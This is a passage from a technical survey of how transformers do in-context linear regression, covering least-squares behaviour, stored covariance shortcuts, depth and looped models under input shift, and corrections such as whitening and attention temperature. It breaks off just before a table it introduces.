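Two explanations remain. The models may have taken a statistical shortcut, relying on the usual noise level and giving too little weight to the evidence in the prompt. Or they may have estimated the noise from the prompt with a method that works only for the levels they saw in training. One could distinguish these by changing the noise in the prompt and measuring how much the predicted uncertainty changes. It should change very little under the first explanation and substantially under the second.

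### Do transformers learn least squares?

The results so far are hard to explain with either the simple account that transformers run least squares or the simple account that they apply a fixed matrix. Researchers have argued mostly about the least-squares account.

Garg and colleagues provide the best evidence that full transformers behave like least squares. They held the examples in a prompt fixed and measured how the model's prediction changed as the query moved. For a linear predictor, the direction of steepest change is the direction of its estimate of w. With 20 or more examples, this direction matched the true w almost perfectly. With fewer, it matched the part of w that the examples determine, as the least-squares estimate does. A single linear layer is less accurate. With H = I and 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, the cosine between its estimate and the true w is about 0.81,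 because it does not correct for the overlap between coordinates in the particular prompt.

However, comparing directions ignores length, so a predictor whose estimates pointed in the right direction but were always nine times too long would score perfectly. The test also used prompts from the training distribution, so it only supports claims about the model's behavior on that distribution.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested their trained layer of linear attention on inputs from wider and narrower ranges than in training, and its loss remained the same as that of a single tuned gradient step. This is good evidence that the layer performs a gradient step, but not that it works on shifted data, because the gradient step fails there too. With their training inputs and a step size of 1.5, the step estimates the weights w as 0.5w on average. When the input range doubles, the average estimate is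 2w. Their result also concerns one layer without a softmax, so it is weak evidence about a 12-layer GPT-2 model.

Hill and colleagues argue that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how transformers generalise. They trained GPT-2-type transformers on noiseless prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions, but confined the training inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested the models on inputs from that subspace, from the ten directions at right angles to it, and from the whole space. Given enough examples, least squares predicts accurately on all three. The transformers did so only on inputs from the training subspace, and even there, with many examples, their error stayed orders of magnitude above that of least squares.

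This result seems to contradict the subspace test by Garg and colleagues, which their model passed. Hill and colleagues suggest that the earlier model could succeed because the shift occurred inside the prompt, between the examples and the query. That describes the orthant test, but in the subspace test the examples and the query came from the same shifted distribution. A better explanation is that Garg and colleagues trained on the whole space and tested on part of it, so every test input lay in directions covered in training, whereas Hill and colleagues trained on part of the space and tested on the rest.

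When no training input has a component in some direction, the input weights for that direction receive no useful training signal. In this respect the result resembles the one for positional encodings. But untrained input weights can't fully explain the failure. Least squares gives the same predictions after any invertible linear change of the inputs, so if the later layers ran least squares on whatever vectors they received, a random but invertible input map would do no harm. The later layers must also depend on the particular directions used in training.

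A program that projected every input onto the training subspace and ran exact least squares there would make no error on any training prompt with ten or more examples. Its normalised error would be 0.67 on inputs from the whole space, with 40 examples, and 1 on inputs at right angles to the training subspace. The program would fail the test, but it would be odd to say that it had not learned least squares. Hill and colleagues' results therefore refute the claim that their transformers learned least squares for all 20-dimensional inputs, but leave open whether a transformer can learn it for the directions it has seen. The high errors on familiar inputs are relevant to that narrower claim, although limited precision could also cause them.

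Hill and colleagues found very similar results when they confined the training weight vectors, instead of the inputs, to a 10-dimensional subspace. That experiment is less informative about shortcuts, because if all tasks lie in a known subspace, the Bayes-optimal predictor also ignores the other directions and would fail on tasks outside that subspace. The failure with confined inputs can't be explained this way, because an optimal predictor doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs.

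Hill and colleagues looked for changes inside the model by examining the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. They computed the singular vectors of these residual vectors just before the final read-out, which are the directions along which they vary most. For familiar prompts, the top two singular vectors tended to be the same from prompt to prompt, and the variation fell off quickly in other directions. Hill and colleagues call this pattern a spectral signature. For shifted prompts, the variation was spread over more directions and the leading ones were unstable. A measure of the signature's strength correlated closely with low error.

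The signature could be useful as a warning that a prompt is unlike the training data, but we can't infer from it what the weights store. A stored covariance might produce it, and so might inputs that enter through untrained weights and scatter the internal vectors in arbitrary directions. The signature's correlation with error doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the error rises in both cases.

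The polynomial experiments by Naim and colleagues point to another mechanism. They attribute the failures of their models outside the training distribution to attention that concentrates on only a few examples. The softmax makes this easy to reproduce. Let the matching score between an example and the query be 0.1 times the dot product of the two inputs, with H = I, d = 20 and 40 examples. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the largest attention weight is typically around 6%. Multiplying the inputs by c multiplies every score by c², so the exponentials spread out rapidly:

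| Input scale | Standard deviation of the scores | Typical largest attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 35% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 75% |

At three times the usual scale, one example supplies most of the answer. A single example cannot determine 20 weights, so a layer that relied on averaging over the prompt would make large errors.

This failure comes from the loss of averaging, whereas a stored covariance multiplies a correct average by the wrong matrix. The failure would disappear on a prompt long enough to keep many examples near the top score, leaving only the factor of c² from before. But it does depend on the factor of 0.1, which training fixed in the weights. That factor gives a useful average only for inputs of about the usual size, so in a loose sense the layer has stored their scale.

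Layer normalisation limits this effect in a GPT-2 model because it fixes the length of the vectors that attention receives, so the scores cannot keep growing with the inputs. That may be why tripling the inputs raised the error of Garg and colleagues' model only to about 0.06. Concentrated attention is probably not the only cause of scale dependence, since the models Naim and colleagues trained without the standard softmax also depended on scale.

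## Does depth repair the failure or make it worse?

Depth can repair the failure or make it worse. A stack of identical linear attention layers can correct for a changed input covariance if the test inputs have less than twice the training variance in every direction. If the variance exceeds that limit in any direction, the error grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### How several layers approximate an inverse

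In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer performs one gradient step. After t layers, the label slot of example i holds yᵢ − w_t·xᵢ, the part of the label that the current estimate w_t does not yet explain. The next layer uses these remainders to improve the estimate:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + G\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(y_i - w_t\cdot x_i)\,x_i\right)$$

Let S = XᵀX/M be the covariance of the prompt's own inputs. Without label noise, the average in brackets equals S(w − w_t), so each layer multiplies the remaining error w − w_t by I − GS. Starting from w₀ = 0, L layers with the same G leave

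$$w - w_L = (I-GS)^L\,w$$

The estimate w_L is the average of the yᵢxᵢ multiplied by the matrix

$$G + (I-GS)G + (I-GS)^2G + \dots + (I-GS)^{L-1}G$$

A single layer has only the first term, the stored matrix. The later terms contain S, which the model computes from the prompt. If the series converges, its sum is S⁻¹, the matrix that least squares uses.

For one-dimensional inputs, G = 1 is the right value when the training variance is 1. If the prompt's variance is 0.5, the sums after one to four layers are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach the correct inverse, 2. If the variance is 4, the sums are 1, −2, 7 and −20, which move further from the correct inverse, 0.25, with each layer.

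### The error after L layers

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, derive the error of such a model on shifted data. They assume linear attention, noiseless labels, the same weights in every layer, and prompts much longer than the input dimension. They train the model to convergence on a single covariance H. Every layer then has G = H⁻¹, and for test inputs with covariance H′ the normalised error is

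$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\left(\left[(I-H^{-1}H')^L\right]^\top H'\,(I-H^{-1}H')^L\right)}{\mathrm{tr}(H')}$$

when the weight vectors vary equally in every direction. On familiar data H′ = H, so a single layer already makes no error. Bordelon and colleagues conclude that depth has no benefit in this setting. Training therefore gives the model no reason to use its extra layers as a general method for inverting matrices.

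To see when depth helps on shifted data, let μᵢ be the eigenvalues of H⁻¹H′. The symmetric matrix C = H′^{1/2}H⁻¹H′^{1/2} has the same eigenvalues, and

$$H'^{1/2}(I-H^{-1}H')^L = (I-C)^L H'^{1/2}$$

Substituting this into the error and expanding in the unit eigenvectors vᵢ of C gives

$$\text{normalised error} = \sum_i p_i\,(1-\mu_i)^{2L}, \qquad p_i = \frac{v_i^\top H' v_i}{\mathrm{tr}(H')}$$

The weights pᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. If every μᵢ lies between 0 and 2, each term shrinks as L grows and the error goes to zero. A μᵢ of exactly 0 adds nothing to the error, because the test inputs do not vary in that direction and pᵢ is zero. If any μᵢ exceeds 2, its term grows without limit. The largest μᵢ is the largest ratio of test variance to training variance in any direction, so the error goes to zero only if this ratio is below 2.

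Multiplying every input by c makes all the μᵢ equal to c², so the single-layer error (c² − 1)² becomes (1 − c²)^{2L}:

| Input scale c | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.037 | 0.0014 | 0.000002 |
| √2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 6,561 | 43 million |

At c = 1/2, each layer removes a quarter of the remaining error. At c = 2, each layer overshoots, so the error triples in size and changes sign.

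Bordelon and colleagues illustrate the failure by rotating the training covariance through a growing angle. The loss rises with the angle at every depth they plot. The formula gives the same pattern for the earlier example, H = diag(2, 0.5), but it also shows that the effect of depth reverses at a certain angle:

| Rotation | Largest μᵢ | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.47 | 0.17 | 0.034 | 0.0015 |
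| 30° | 2.08 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| 45° | 2.76 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 69 |
| 90° | 4 | 7.3 | 65 | 5,249 |

The reversal comes at about 28 degrees, where the largest eigenvalue reaches 2. The angle would be smaller if the variances in the training covariance differed more.

### Short prompts and unfinished training

Depth helps on familiar data when prompts are short, because S then differs from H and the extra layers can correct for the difference. The theory by Bordelon and colleagues gives normalised errors of 0.33 for one layer, 0.19 for two, 0.083 for four and zero for unlimited depth. These values assume a large dimension, H = I, no noise and twice as many examples as dimensions.

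This gain makes the model more fragile. On a finite prompt, the eigenvalues of GS must stay below 2, and with two examples per dimension the eigenvalues of S already reach 2.9. The best four-layer model has G ≈ 0.667I, which puts the largest eigenvalue of GS at about 1.94 on familiar data. A four-layer model does worse than always predicting zero once the inputs are about 17% too large, compared with 41% for a single layer. When the inputs double, the four-layer error is about 111,000, compared with 6,561 on long prompts.

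The assumption that training has converged also matters. Bordelon and colleagues show that, if tasks vary equally in every direction, learning the entry of G for a direction with input variance λ takes time that scales as 1/λ³. A direction with a tenth of the variance therefore takes about a thousand times as long. If training stops early, G is still too small in the low-variance directions, where the full H⁻¹ would do the most harm if test inputs varied more along them. Stopping early, like training on short prompts, makes the model less accurate on familiar data but more robust to this kind of shift.

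### Separate weights in each layer

Ordinary transformers have different weights in each layer. If layer t has its own matrix G_t, the remaining error on a long prompt is the product of the factors I − G_tH′. On the training covariance, a single layer with G_t = H⁻¹ makes this product zero, whatever the other layers' weights are. Many solutions therefore have zero error when training uses one covariance, but they behave differently on shifted data. Bordelon and colleagues analyse separate layers only for training covariances randomly rotated from prompt to prompt. In that setting, layers that start out equal stay equal.

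Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, prove how large the errors of some of these solutions can be. They consider training distributions with many covariances, whose eigenvalues lie between α and β, with β at least ten times α. For some such distribution, there are weights with zero training error whose error on other covariances in the same range grows at least as fast as 9^{L−1}.

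A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose that the training prompts have input variance 1 or 10, and that a four-layer model has G = 1 in three layers and G = 0.1 in the fourth. It makes no error on either kind of prompt. On inputs with variance 8, the remaining error is

$$(1-8)^3\,(1-0.8)\,w = -68.6\,w$$

and the normalised error is about 4,700. Two layers with G = 1 and two with G = 0.1 would also fit the training data perfectly, but their normalised error at variance 8 would be only 3.8.

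Gatmiry and colleagues describe multilayer transformers as prone to overfitting, but their theorem proves only that weights that overfit exist, not that training finds them. Their experiments give some evidence that training finds less robust weights when layers are separate than when they are shared. They trained linear attention models on ten-dimensional inputs, with 20 examples per prompt and covariances sI, where s took 2, 5 or 9 values between 1 and 8. They then tested the models with s shifted by up to 0.5 from the training values. The models with separate layers lost more accuracy than those with shared layers in all three cases.

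A fixed stack of these layers cannot give the right answer at every scale, whatever its weights. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that, for any prompt and any weights, multiplying the examples by some factor between 1 and 36L², where L is the number of layers, makes the prediction wrong by at least a quarter of the correct value. The result applies to layers that update only the labels, not the inputs. With linear attention, the output of such a stack is a polynomial in the scale of the examples. This polynomial has no constant term, and such a polynomial of limited degree cannot stay close to a non-zero constant over a wide range. A model that can also update its inputs has a similar limit, with a factor between 1 and 2^L.

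The number of layers therefore has to grow with the range of variances. For layers that update only the labels, it must grow at least as fast as √(β/α). Gatmiry and colleagues show that Chebyshev iteration, a form of gradient descent with carefully varied step sizes, achieves this rate, while a fixed step size needs a number of layers proportional to β/α. If β/α increases by a factor of 100, Chebyshev iteration needs about 10 times as many layers and a fixed step size needs about 100 times as many.

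### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies one layer's weights repeatedly, so its layers cannot specialise in different training covariances. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) prove that the best looped linear model for a single covariance has G close to H⁻¹. Looping alone therefore does not remove the stored matrix. For H = I, they also prove that gradient flow brings the model close to this solution.

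A form of the eigenvalue rule had been proved before Bordelon and colleagues derived the exact error. If the ratio of test to training variance in every direction lies between ζ and 2 − ζ for some ζ between 0 and 1 (formally, ζH ⪯ H′ ⪯ (2 − ζ)H), then on long prompts the squared error falls roughly as (1 − ζ)^{2L}, where L is the number of layers. This earlier theorem gives an upper bound inside the range but does not cover shifts outside it, where the exact formula shows that the error grows.

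For ten-dimensional inputs and four loops, the proof that G is close to H⁻¹ requires about 670 billion examples per prompt. Training seems to need far fewer. In five-dimensional experiments with H = I, G came close to the identity even when a prompt had fewer examples than dimensions.

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained looped models with two or five loops on H = I and tested them on a different covariance. The error was higher than on the training covariance, but it kept falling as they added loops beyond the number used in training. They take this as evidence that the model has learned a good iterative algorithm, which is reasonable if "good" means good within a limited range of covariances. Under their theorem, extra loops would increase the error outside that range.

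A looped model trained on several covariances has a guarantee that a model with separate layers lacks. Its single matrix G must be small enough not to overshoot on the largest training variances, so it cannot overshoot on smaller ones either. In their paper on depth, Gatmiry and colleagues prove that such a model has low error on test covariances with eigenvalues between α and somewhat below β, provided that the training data include variances near β in every direction. With L loops, the gap below β shrinks only as 1/L. For ten-dimensional inputs, 20 loops and a target error of 0.01, the theorem covers eigenvalues up to about 65% of β at best. It does not cover variances above those in training.

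Experiments on looped models outside this theory give more mixed results. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) compares looped and ordinary transformers on linear regression with skewed covariances, noisy labels and inputs three times the usual size. The looped model had a smaller error peak on noisy labels, as if it used a small ridge penalty. But this preference for simple solutions could hurt it when the scale of the inputs changed. Gatmiry and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that looped models are robust, but that reading is too general because it does not always hold when the input scale changes.

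### Writing out the gradient steps

A model can also reuse its weights by adding intermediate results to its own prompt, as language models do when they produce a chain of thought. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) trains one layer of linear attention to output an estimate of w instead of a label. The model appends the estimate to the prompt as a new column, then uses the longer prompt to compute the next estimate.

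Training uses noiseless prompts with H = I. At each step but the last, the target is the weight vector that true gradient descent with a fixed step size η would reach next. The last target is w itself. Huang and colleagues prove that, from a suitable starting point, gradient flow brings the model close to G = ηI. They then prove that the trained model also recovers w when the test covariance H′ has all its eigenvalues between

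$$\frac{\delta}{\eta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2-\delta}{\eta}$$

for some constant δ > 0. This is the same eigenvalue rule, with ηI in place of H⁻¹. The proof also has to deal with a problem that looped models do not have. In training, the model reads correct intermediate estimates, but at test time it reads its own, so its mistakes could accumulate. Huang and colleagues show that the total effect of these mistakes stays small.

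A smaller step size gives a wider range. Their experiments use η = 0.4, for which the upper limit is a variance of 5, so on long prompts the inputs could be a little more than twice their usual size. The cost is slower convergence, which extra steps can make up for. On long prompts, the formula gives these normalised errors for gradient descent with η = 0.4:

| Test variance | 10 steps | 40 steps |
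|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.00004 | almost 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.12 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.00004 | almost 0 |
| 9 | 200 million | larger still |

The theorem allows more steps at test time than in training. However, the main experiments by Huang and colleagues, with ten-dimensional inputs and 20 examples, test only on data like that seen in training. The error was near zero with 10 steps and kept falling as they trained models with up to 40. The robustness to new covariances is therefore proved, but these experiments don't test it. It also depends on unusually helpful training, because the targets include each gradient step and fix the step size in advance.

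Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on the looped model's final error, which shows that looping helps when H = I and the number of examples is roughly proportional to the dimension. They point out that the earlier bound was higher than the error of a single layer, so it did not prove this.

### Newton-like methods

Gradient descent adds one power of S per layer. Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix doubles the number of terms at each step:

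$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad I - M_{k+1}S = (I-M_kS)^2$$

Four iterations therefore match 16 gradient steps from the same starting matrix. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports experiments in which trained transformers behave much more like this iteration than like gradient descent. It also proves by construction that weights exist with which one layer computes one iteration, but the proof does not show that training finds those weights.

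*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) studies how well linear attention with small feed-forward networks can carry out Newton's method for linear and logistic regression. It also examines what a transformer can compute, but a model's behavior on shifted inputs depends on the weights it learns in training.

Even with faster convergence, the method still fails when inputs are too large. The construction starts from M₀ = aS, where a is a number, and the iteration converges only if a times the square of each eigenvalue of S is below 2. A program that chose a from the prompt would always satisfy this condition. If a is instead fixed in the weights, multiplying the inputs by c multiplies each of these products by c⁴. With a = 1 and a training variance of 1, inputs 25% larger than in training give a normalised error of about 120,000 after four iterations on a long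 prompt. A stored a therefore causes the same kind of failure as a stored G, but it tolerates a narrower range of input scales and the error grows faster.

### Why full transformers do not blow up in this way

Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer does not follow the depth formula. For inputs of twice the usual size, the formula gives 12 identical linear layers a normalised error of 3²⁴, or about 280 billion, but the transformer's corrected error was 0.011. For inputs at a third of their usual size, the formula gives 0.06, but the transformer's corrected error was 2.7. The transformer was therefore not simply repeating a gradient step with a stored H⁻¹.

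Normalisation could prevent the explosion. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies a task with yes-or-no labels and a method that divides each gradient by its length. Each step then moves the estimate a fixed distance, however large the gradient is, so the error can't multiply from layer to layer. In experiments with 20 or 30 dimensions and 500 examples, looping a trained layer reduced the error on every shifted distribution tested. The looped model stayed close to normalised gradient descent throughout and did better than ordinary gradient descent.

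*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) also proves a theorem about normalised layers on shifted data, but for a different task, finding the direction in which a prompt's inputs vary most. The power method does this by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the inputs' covariance matrix and rescaling the result to length 1. The theorem establishes a performance gap between looped models trained with and without layer normalisation, and it allows the test inputs to have a different distribution from the training inputs. But every test input must have length 1, so the theorem does not cover changes in the scale of the inputs.

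## Can varied inputs in training, or a correction at test time, remove the shortcut?

Varied inputs in training don't remove the shortcut from a single layer of linear attention, which stores a compromise between the covariances in its training data. A deeper model can learn a procedure that works whichever way the inputs are spread, though the procedure still depends on their overall scale. Rescaling the inputs at test time can remove the mismatch with the training data, but this is reliable only when a prompt has clearly more examples than dimensions.

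### One layer stores a compromise

Zhang and colleagues give each training prompt its own diagonal covariance, with independent random variances λ₁, …, λ_d. They prove (Theorem 4.5) that gradient flow from a suitable starting point still reaches a global minimum if the variances are positive and have finite third moments. But the layer uses the same matrix G for every prompt, whatever its covariance.

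For long prompts, the best G takes a few lines to derive. Consider one coordinate with variance λ, and let g be the corresponding diagonal entry of G. The layer estimates the coordinate's weight as gλ times its true value, so the coordinate adds λ(1 − gλ)² to the squared error. Averaging over the training covariances gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] - 2g\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2] + g^2\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3], \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad g = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]}$$

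The inverse of g is an average of the training variances weighted by their squares, so the compromise favours prompts with large inputs. If half the prompts have variance 1 and half variance 4, g ≈ 0.26, and the layer's estimates are 5% too large at variance 4 and 74% too small at variance 1.

Zhang and colleagues work through the case of variances from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The three averages are then 1, 2 and 6, so g = 1/3, and the normalised error is

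$$1 - \frac{4}{3} + \frac{6}{9} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Adding examples to the prompt does not remove this error. The layer is right only when the variance is exactly 3, and only 5% of the variances are larger than 3.

Zhang and colleagues describe the failure differently. They average the prediction over covariances and get one third of the correct value, which equals the normalised error only by coincidence. Their average treats the query as fixed, but a prompt's query is drawn with the same covariance as its examples. Large queries therefore tend to come with large variances, for which the layer shrinks its estimates less. For queries drawn this way, the best-fitting line of predictions against correct labels has a slope of two thirds, so the layer is less wrong than the figure of one third suggests.

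More data or longer training would not help, because the layer has already reached the minimum of its loss. For any distribution of variances, the minimum is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]}$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this error is zero only if the variance never changes. Short prompts add to the error. In 20 dimensions, with 40 examples per prompt in both training and test, the theorem gives g ≈ 0.28 and a normalised error of 0.45, compared with 0.34 for a layer trained and tested on H = I.

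Varied training does make the layer less fragile, as the errors on long prompts show:

| Test inputs | Trained on H = I | Trained on exponential variances |
|---|---|---|
| H = I | 0 | 0.44 |
| Exponential variances | 3 | 0.33 |
| Exponential variances × 4 | 81 | 6.3 |
| Exponential variances × 9 | 451 | 43 |

The gain comes entirely from a smaller G. The layer trained on varied inputs makes smaller predictions everywhere, which limits its errors on large inputs but makes it less accurate on inputs where the other layer's predictions are perfect.

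### Full transformers gain more from varied training

Zhang and colleagues also trained some of their GPT-2 models on exponential variances. When the test variances were multiplied by 4 or 9, these models did better than the ones trained on H = I, but they still did worse than least squares when the multiplier was 9. Errors were smaller for models trained on longer prompts.

The range of variances in training may explain why a multiplier of 9 was too large. Zhang and colleagues followed the training procedure of Garg and colleagues, who used 32 million prompts. Among these, the largest variance of any coordinate would be around 20. With a multiplier of 4, the largest variance in a test prompt is typically about 14, which is very rare in training but does occur. With a multiplier of 9, it is about 32, which almost certainly never occurs in training. If so, varied training widened the range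 of inputs the models could handle but did not teach them a method that works at every scale.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their models that predict both a label and its uncertainty. For each training prompt they drew eight variances uniformly between 0 and 2, and they call this procedure meta-training. They compared the resulting models with models trained on H = I, using four kinds of test inputs:

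- variance 4 in every direction
- variances of 8/i for i from 1 to 8, so from 8 down to 1
- variances of 8/i², so from 8 down to 0.125
- variances of 8/i, with a random rotation for each prompt

In all four cases, the models trained on varied covariances came closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor for both the label and the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues note that the four test distributions differ considerably from the training distribution. All include variances at least twice as large as any in training, and the last also has correlated coordinates, which never appeared in training.

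However, a lower error in all four tests doesn't show that the shortcut has gone. A single linear layer would pass the same comparison. Trained on variances between 0 and 2, it stores g = 2/3 instead of 1, and on long prompts its normalised errors are:

| Test inputs | Trained on H = I | Trained on variances from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 4 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 8/i | 20 | 7.5 |
| 8/i² | 32 | 12 |
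| 8/i, rotated | 20 | 7.5 |

All four tests use inputs with a higher total variance than in training, so any change that makes predictions smaller will look like an improvement. The full transformers in the experiment probably do more than shrink their predictions, but checking this would require testing them on smaller inputs as well. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with least squares is a stricter test, and their models did not fully pass it.

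### Random rotations push the model towards gradient descent

Sharing the weights across two layers would lower the error on exponential variances from 0.33 to 0.21 at best. Depth helps here because no single matrix is correct for every prompt. Bordelon and colleagues work out this effect exactly for a different kind of variation in the training inputs. They apply a new random rotation to the input covariance for each training prompt. All prompts then have the same set of variances, but in different directions, so no fixed matrix can correct for them.

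They prove that training from zero leads to G = ηI, a single step size for every direction. Since all orientations are equally likely, rotating G leaves the average loss unchanged. By this symmetry, whenever G is a multiple of the identity, the gradient of the loss is too, so G keeps that form throughout training. The model therefore performs plain gradient descent on the prompt's examples, without the stored H⁻¹ that models trained on a fixed covariance use.

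On long noiseless prompts, if the tasks vary equally in every direction, L such layers have a normalised error of

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\,(1-\eta\lambda_k)^{2L}}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

and training finds the η that makes this smallest. The next table compares the two kinds of training for variances of 2 and 0.5. The first two error columns are for models trained on H = diag(2, 0.5) in one orientation, and the last is for models trained on random rotations of it.

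| Layers | One orientation, same at test | One orientation, turned by 90° at test | Random rotations, any orientation at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.3 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0 | 65 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0 | 5,249 | 0.0067 |
| 8 | 0 | 34 million | 0.00012 |

The model trained on rotations is more robust, but it does worse on familiar data. A model fitted to one known orientation makes no error with a single layer, while the more general model needs several layers to get close to zero error, however long the prompt is.

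The price is higher when the variances differ more. Bordelon and colleagues consider variances that fall as a power of k, so that λ_k is proportional to k^{−ν}. The step size can't be much larger than the inverse of the largest variance, so after L steps the model has fitted only the directions with a variance above roughly 1/L. These are the first L^{1/ν} directions. If the share of the label's variance that lies beyond the first k directions falls as k^{−νβ}, the remaining error falls as

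$$\left(L^{1/\nu}\right)^{-\nu\beta} = L^{-\beta}$$

When the variances are 1/k² and tasks vary equally in every direction, β is 1/2, so halving the error takes four times as many layers. Models trained on a fixed covariance have no such term.

Bordelon and colleagues also limit the model's width, which they define as the number of input features it can use. With width n, the remaining error from missing features falls as n^{−νβ}. Balancing this against L^{−β} gives a depth proportional to n^ν, so in the example with variances of 1/k², a model twice as wide should be four times as deep. Deeper models again had lower error in experiments with softmax attention, trained with Adam. This agrees with the theory's prediction about depth but doesn't establish that the softmax models learned plain gradient descent.

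The resulting algorithm, which Bordelon and colleagues call "general purpose", handles changes of direction but not changes of scale, because η is still fixed in the weights at a value that suits the training variances. With four layers, training on rotations gives η ≈ 0.72 in the example above. The model does worse than always predicting zero once the inputs are about 19% larger than in training, compared with 41% for a four-layer model trained on one orientation. When the inputs double, its error is about 200,000, compared with 6,561 for the single-orientation model. Training on random rotations removes the stored directions but makes the model more dependent on the stored scale. Adding different scales to the training data would force a smaller step size, so the model would need even more layers.

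### Rescaling the inputs at test time

Instead of retraining the model, one can change the test inputs to have the covariance it expects. Let S = XᵀX/M be the covariance of the prompt's own inputs, and replace each input x, including the query, with

$$\tilde x = H^{1/2} S^{-1/2} x$$

The factor S^{−1/2} makes the inputs vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening, and H^{1/2} then gives them the training covariance. The labels stay the same. Substituting the new inputs into the layer's formula gives

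$$\hat y = x_q^\top S^{-1/2} H^{1/2}\, G\, H^{1/2} S^{-1/2}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\right)$$

If the training prompts were long, G is H⁻¹ and cancels the two factors of H^{1/2}. This leaves S⁻¹ times the average of the yᵢxᵢ, which is the least squares estimate. H no longer appears in the formula, so a mismatch between training and test covariance no longer affects the estimate, whatever the test covariance is.

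In the earlier one-dimensional example, where w = 3 and the input variance rises from 1 to 4, the layer estimated w as 12. Whitening halves the inputs, so each label is now 6 times its input, and the layer correctly estimates 6. The query is halved too, so the prediction is right.

Whitening does more harm than good when there are few examples. If M is smaller than d, S has no inverse. If M is only slightly larger than d, inverting S greatly amplifies the label noise, as it does in least squares, where the noise adds σ²d/(M − d − 1) to the squared error for Gaussian inputs.

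The next table gives the normalised errors of a single layer trained on H = I, with d = 20, N = 40 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The test prompts have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

| Test length M | Familiar inputs, no correction | Doubled inputs, no correction | Whitened inputs, any covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.71 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| 25 | 0.66 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 0.51 | 5.0 | 0.51 |
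| 100 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 0.27 |

With two examples per dimension, whitening adds almost no error on familiar data and removes the added error on shifted data. With 25 examples, it makes predictions worse than always predicting zero, although the layer does reasonably well on familiar inputs without it. Whitening does not undo the shrinkage from short training prompts, so an error of about 0.26 remains on very long test prompts.

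Adding a penalty to S before inverting it would make the correction safer on short prompts. But with the right penalty, and with G equal to H⁻¹, the corrected layer is exactly ridge regression. The preprocessing step then solves most of the regression problem outside the model by doing the matrix inversion that the layer could not do, and the attention layer only averages the yᵢxᵢ.

A more modest correction is to divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation in the prompt. Each variance estimate has a relative error of about √(2/M), or 22% with 40 examples, regardless of the dimension. For a layer trained on H = I, this would undo the exponential variances of Zhang and colleagues, because those covariances are diagonal. It would not undo a rotation, because it can't remove correlations between coordinates.

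### Changing the attention temperature

An even simpler correction is to change one number in the model, the attention temperature τ. Softmax attention divides its matching scores by τ before exponentiating them, so a higher temperature spreads attention more evenly over the examples. This is different from the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. In *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, Demir and Doğan (2025) leave the weights unchanged and look for the τ that minimizes error on shifted data.

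The theory covers one layer with an approximation to softmax attention that keeps the attention weights adding up to 1. It allows changes in the mean and covariance of both the inputs and the tasks, and in the label noise. The approximation subtracts the average input, so a shift in the input mean does no harm, unlike in linear attention. The other shifts affect the layer much as they affect linear attention.

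The error is a quadratic function of 1/τ, so it has a single best value. Demir and Doğan simplify it for a model trained on inputs and tasks with variance 1 in every direction, with τ = 1. If the test inputs have variance a, the test tasks have variance b and the test noise has variance σ², the best temperature is approximately

$$\tau_{\text{opt}} \approx a + \frac{1}{M}\left(ad + \frac{\sigma^2}{b}\right)$$

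On long prompts, the temperature τ equals a, because dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as replacing G with G/τ. If the inputs double, their variance is 4 and the predictions are 4 times too large, so τ = 4 corrects them exactly. The second term raises the temperature on short or noisy prompts, where smaller predictions are safer.

A temperature is a single number, so it can't correct different directions by different amounts. For exponential variances, the best temperature for a layer trained on H = I is 3, which turns G = I into I/3. Zhang and colleagues obtain the same matrix by training on those variances, so the best temperature and retraining on varied data give the same error here, 1/3.

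Temperature is more useful when combined with depth. Raising the temperature in every layer can bring a stack of identical linear attention layers back into the range where extra layers reduce the error. For the earlier example, where training used H = diag(2, 0.5) and the test covariance is turned by 90 degrees, the errors on long prompts are:

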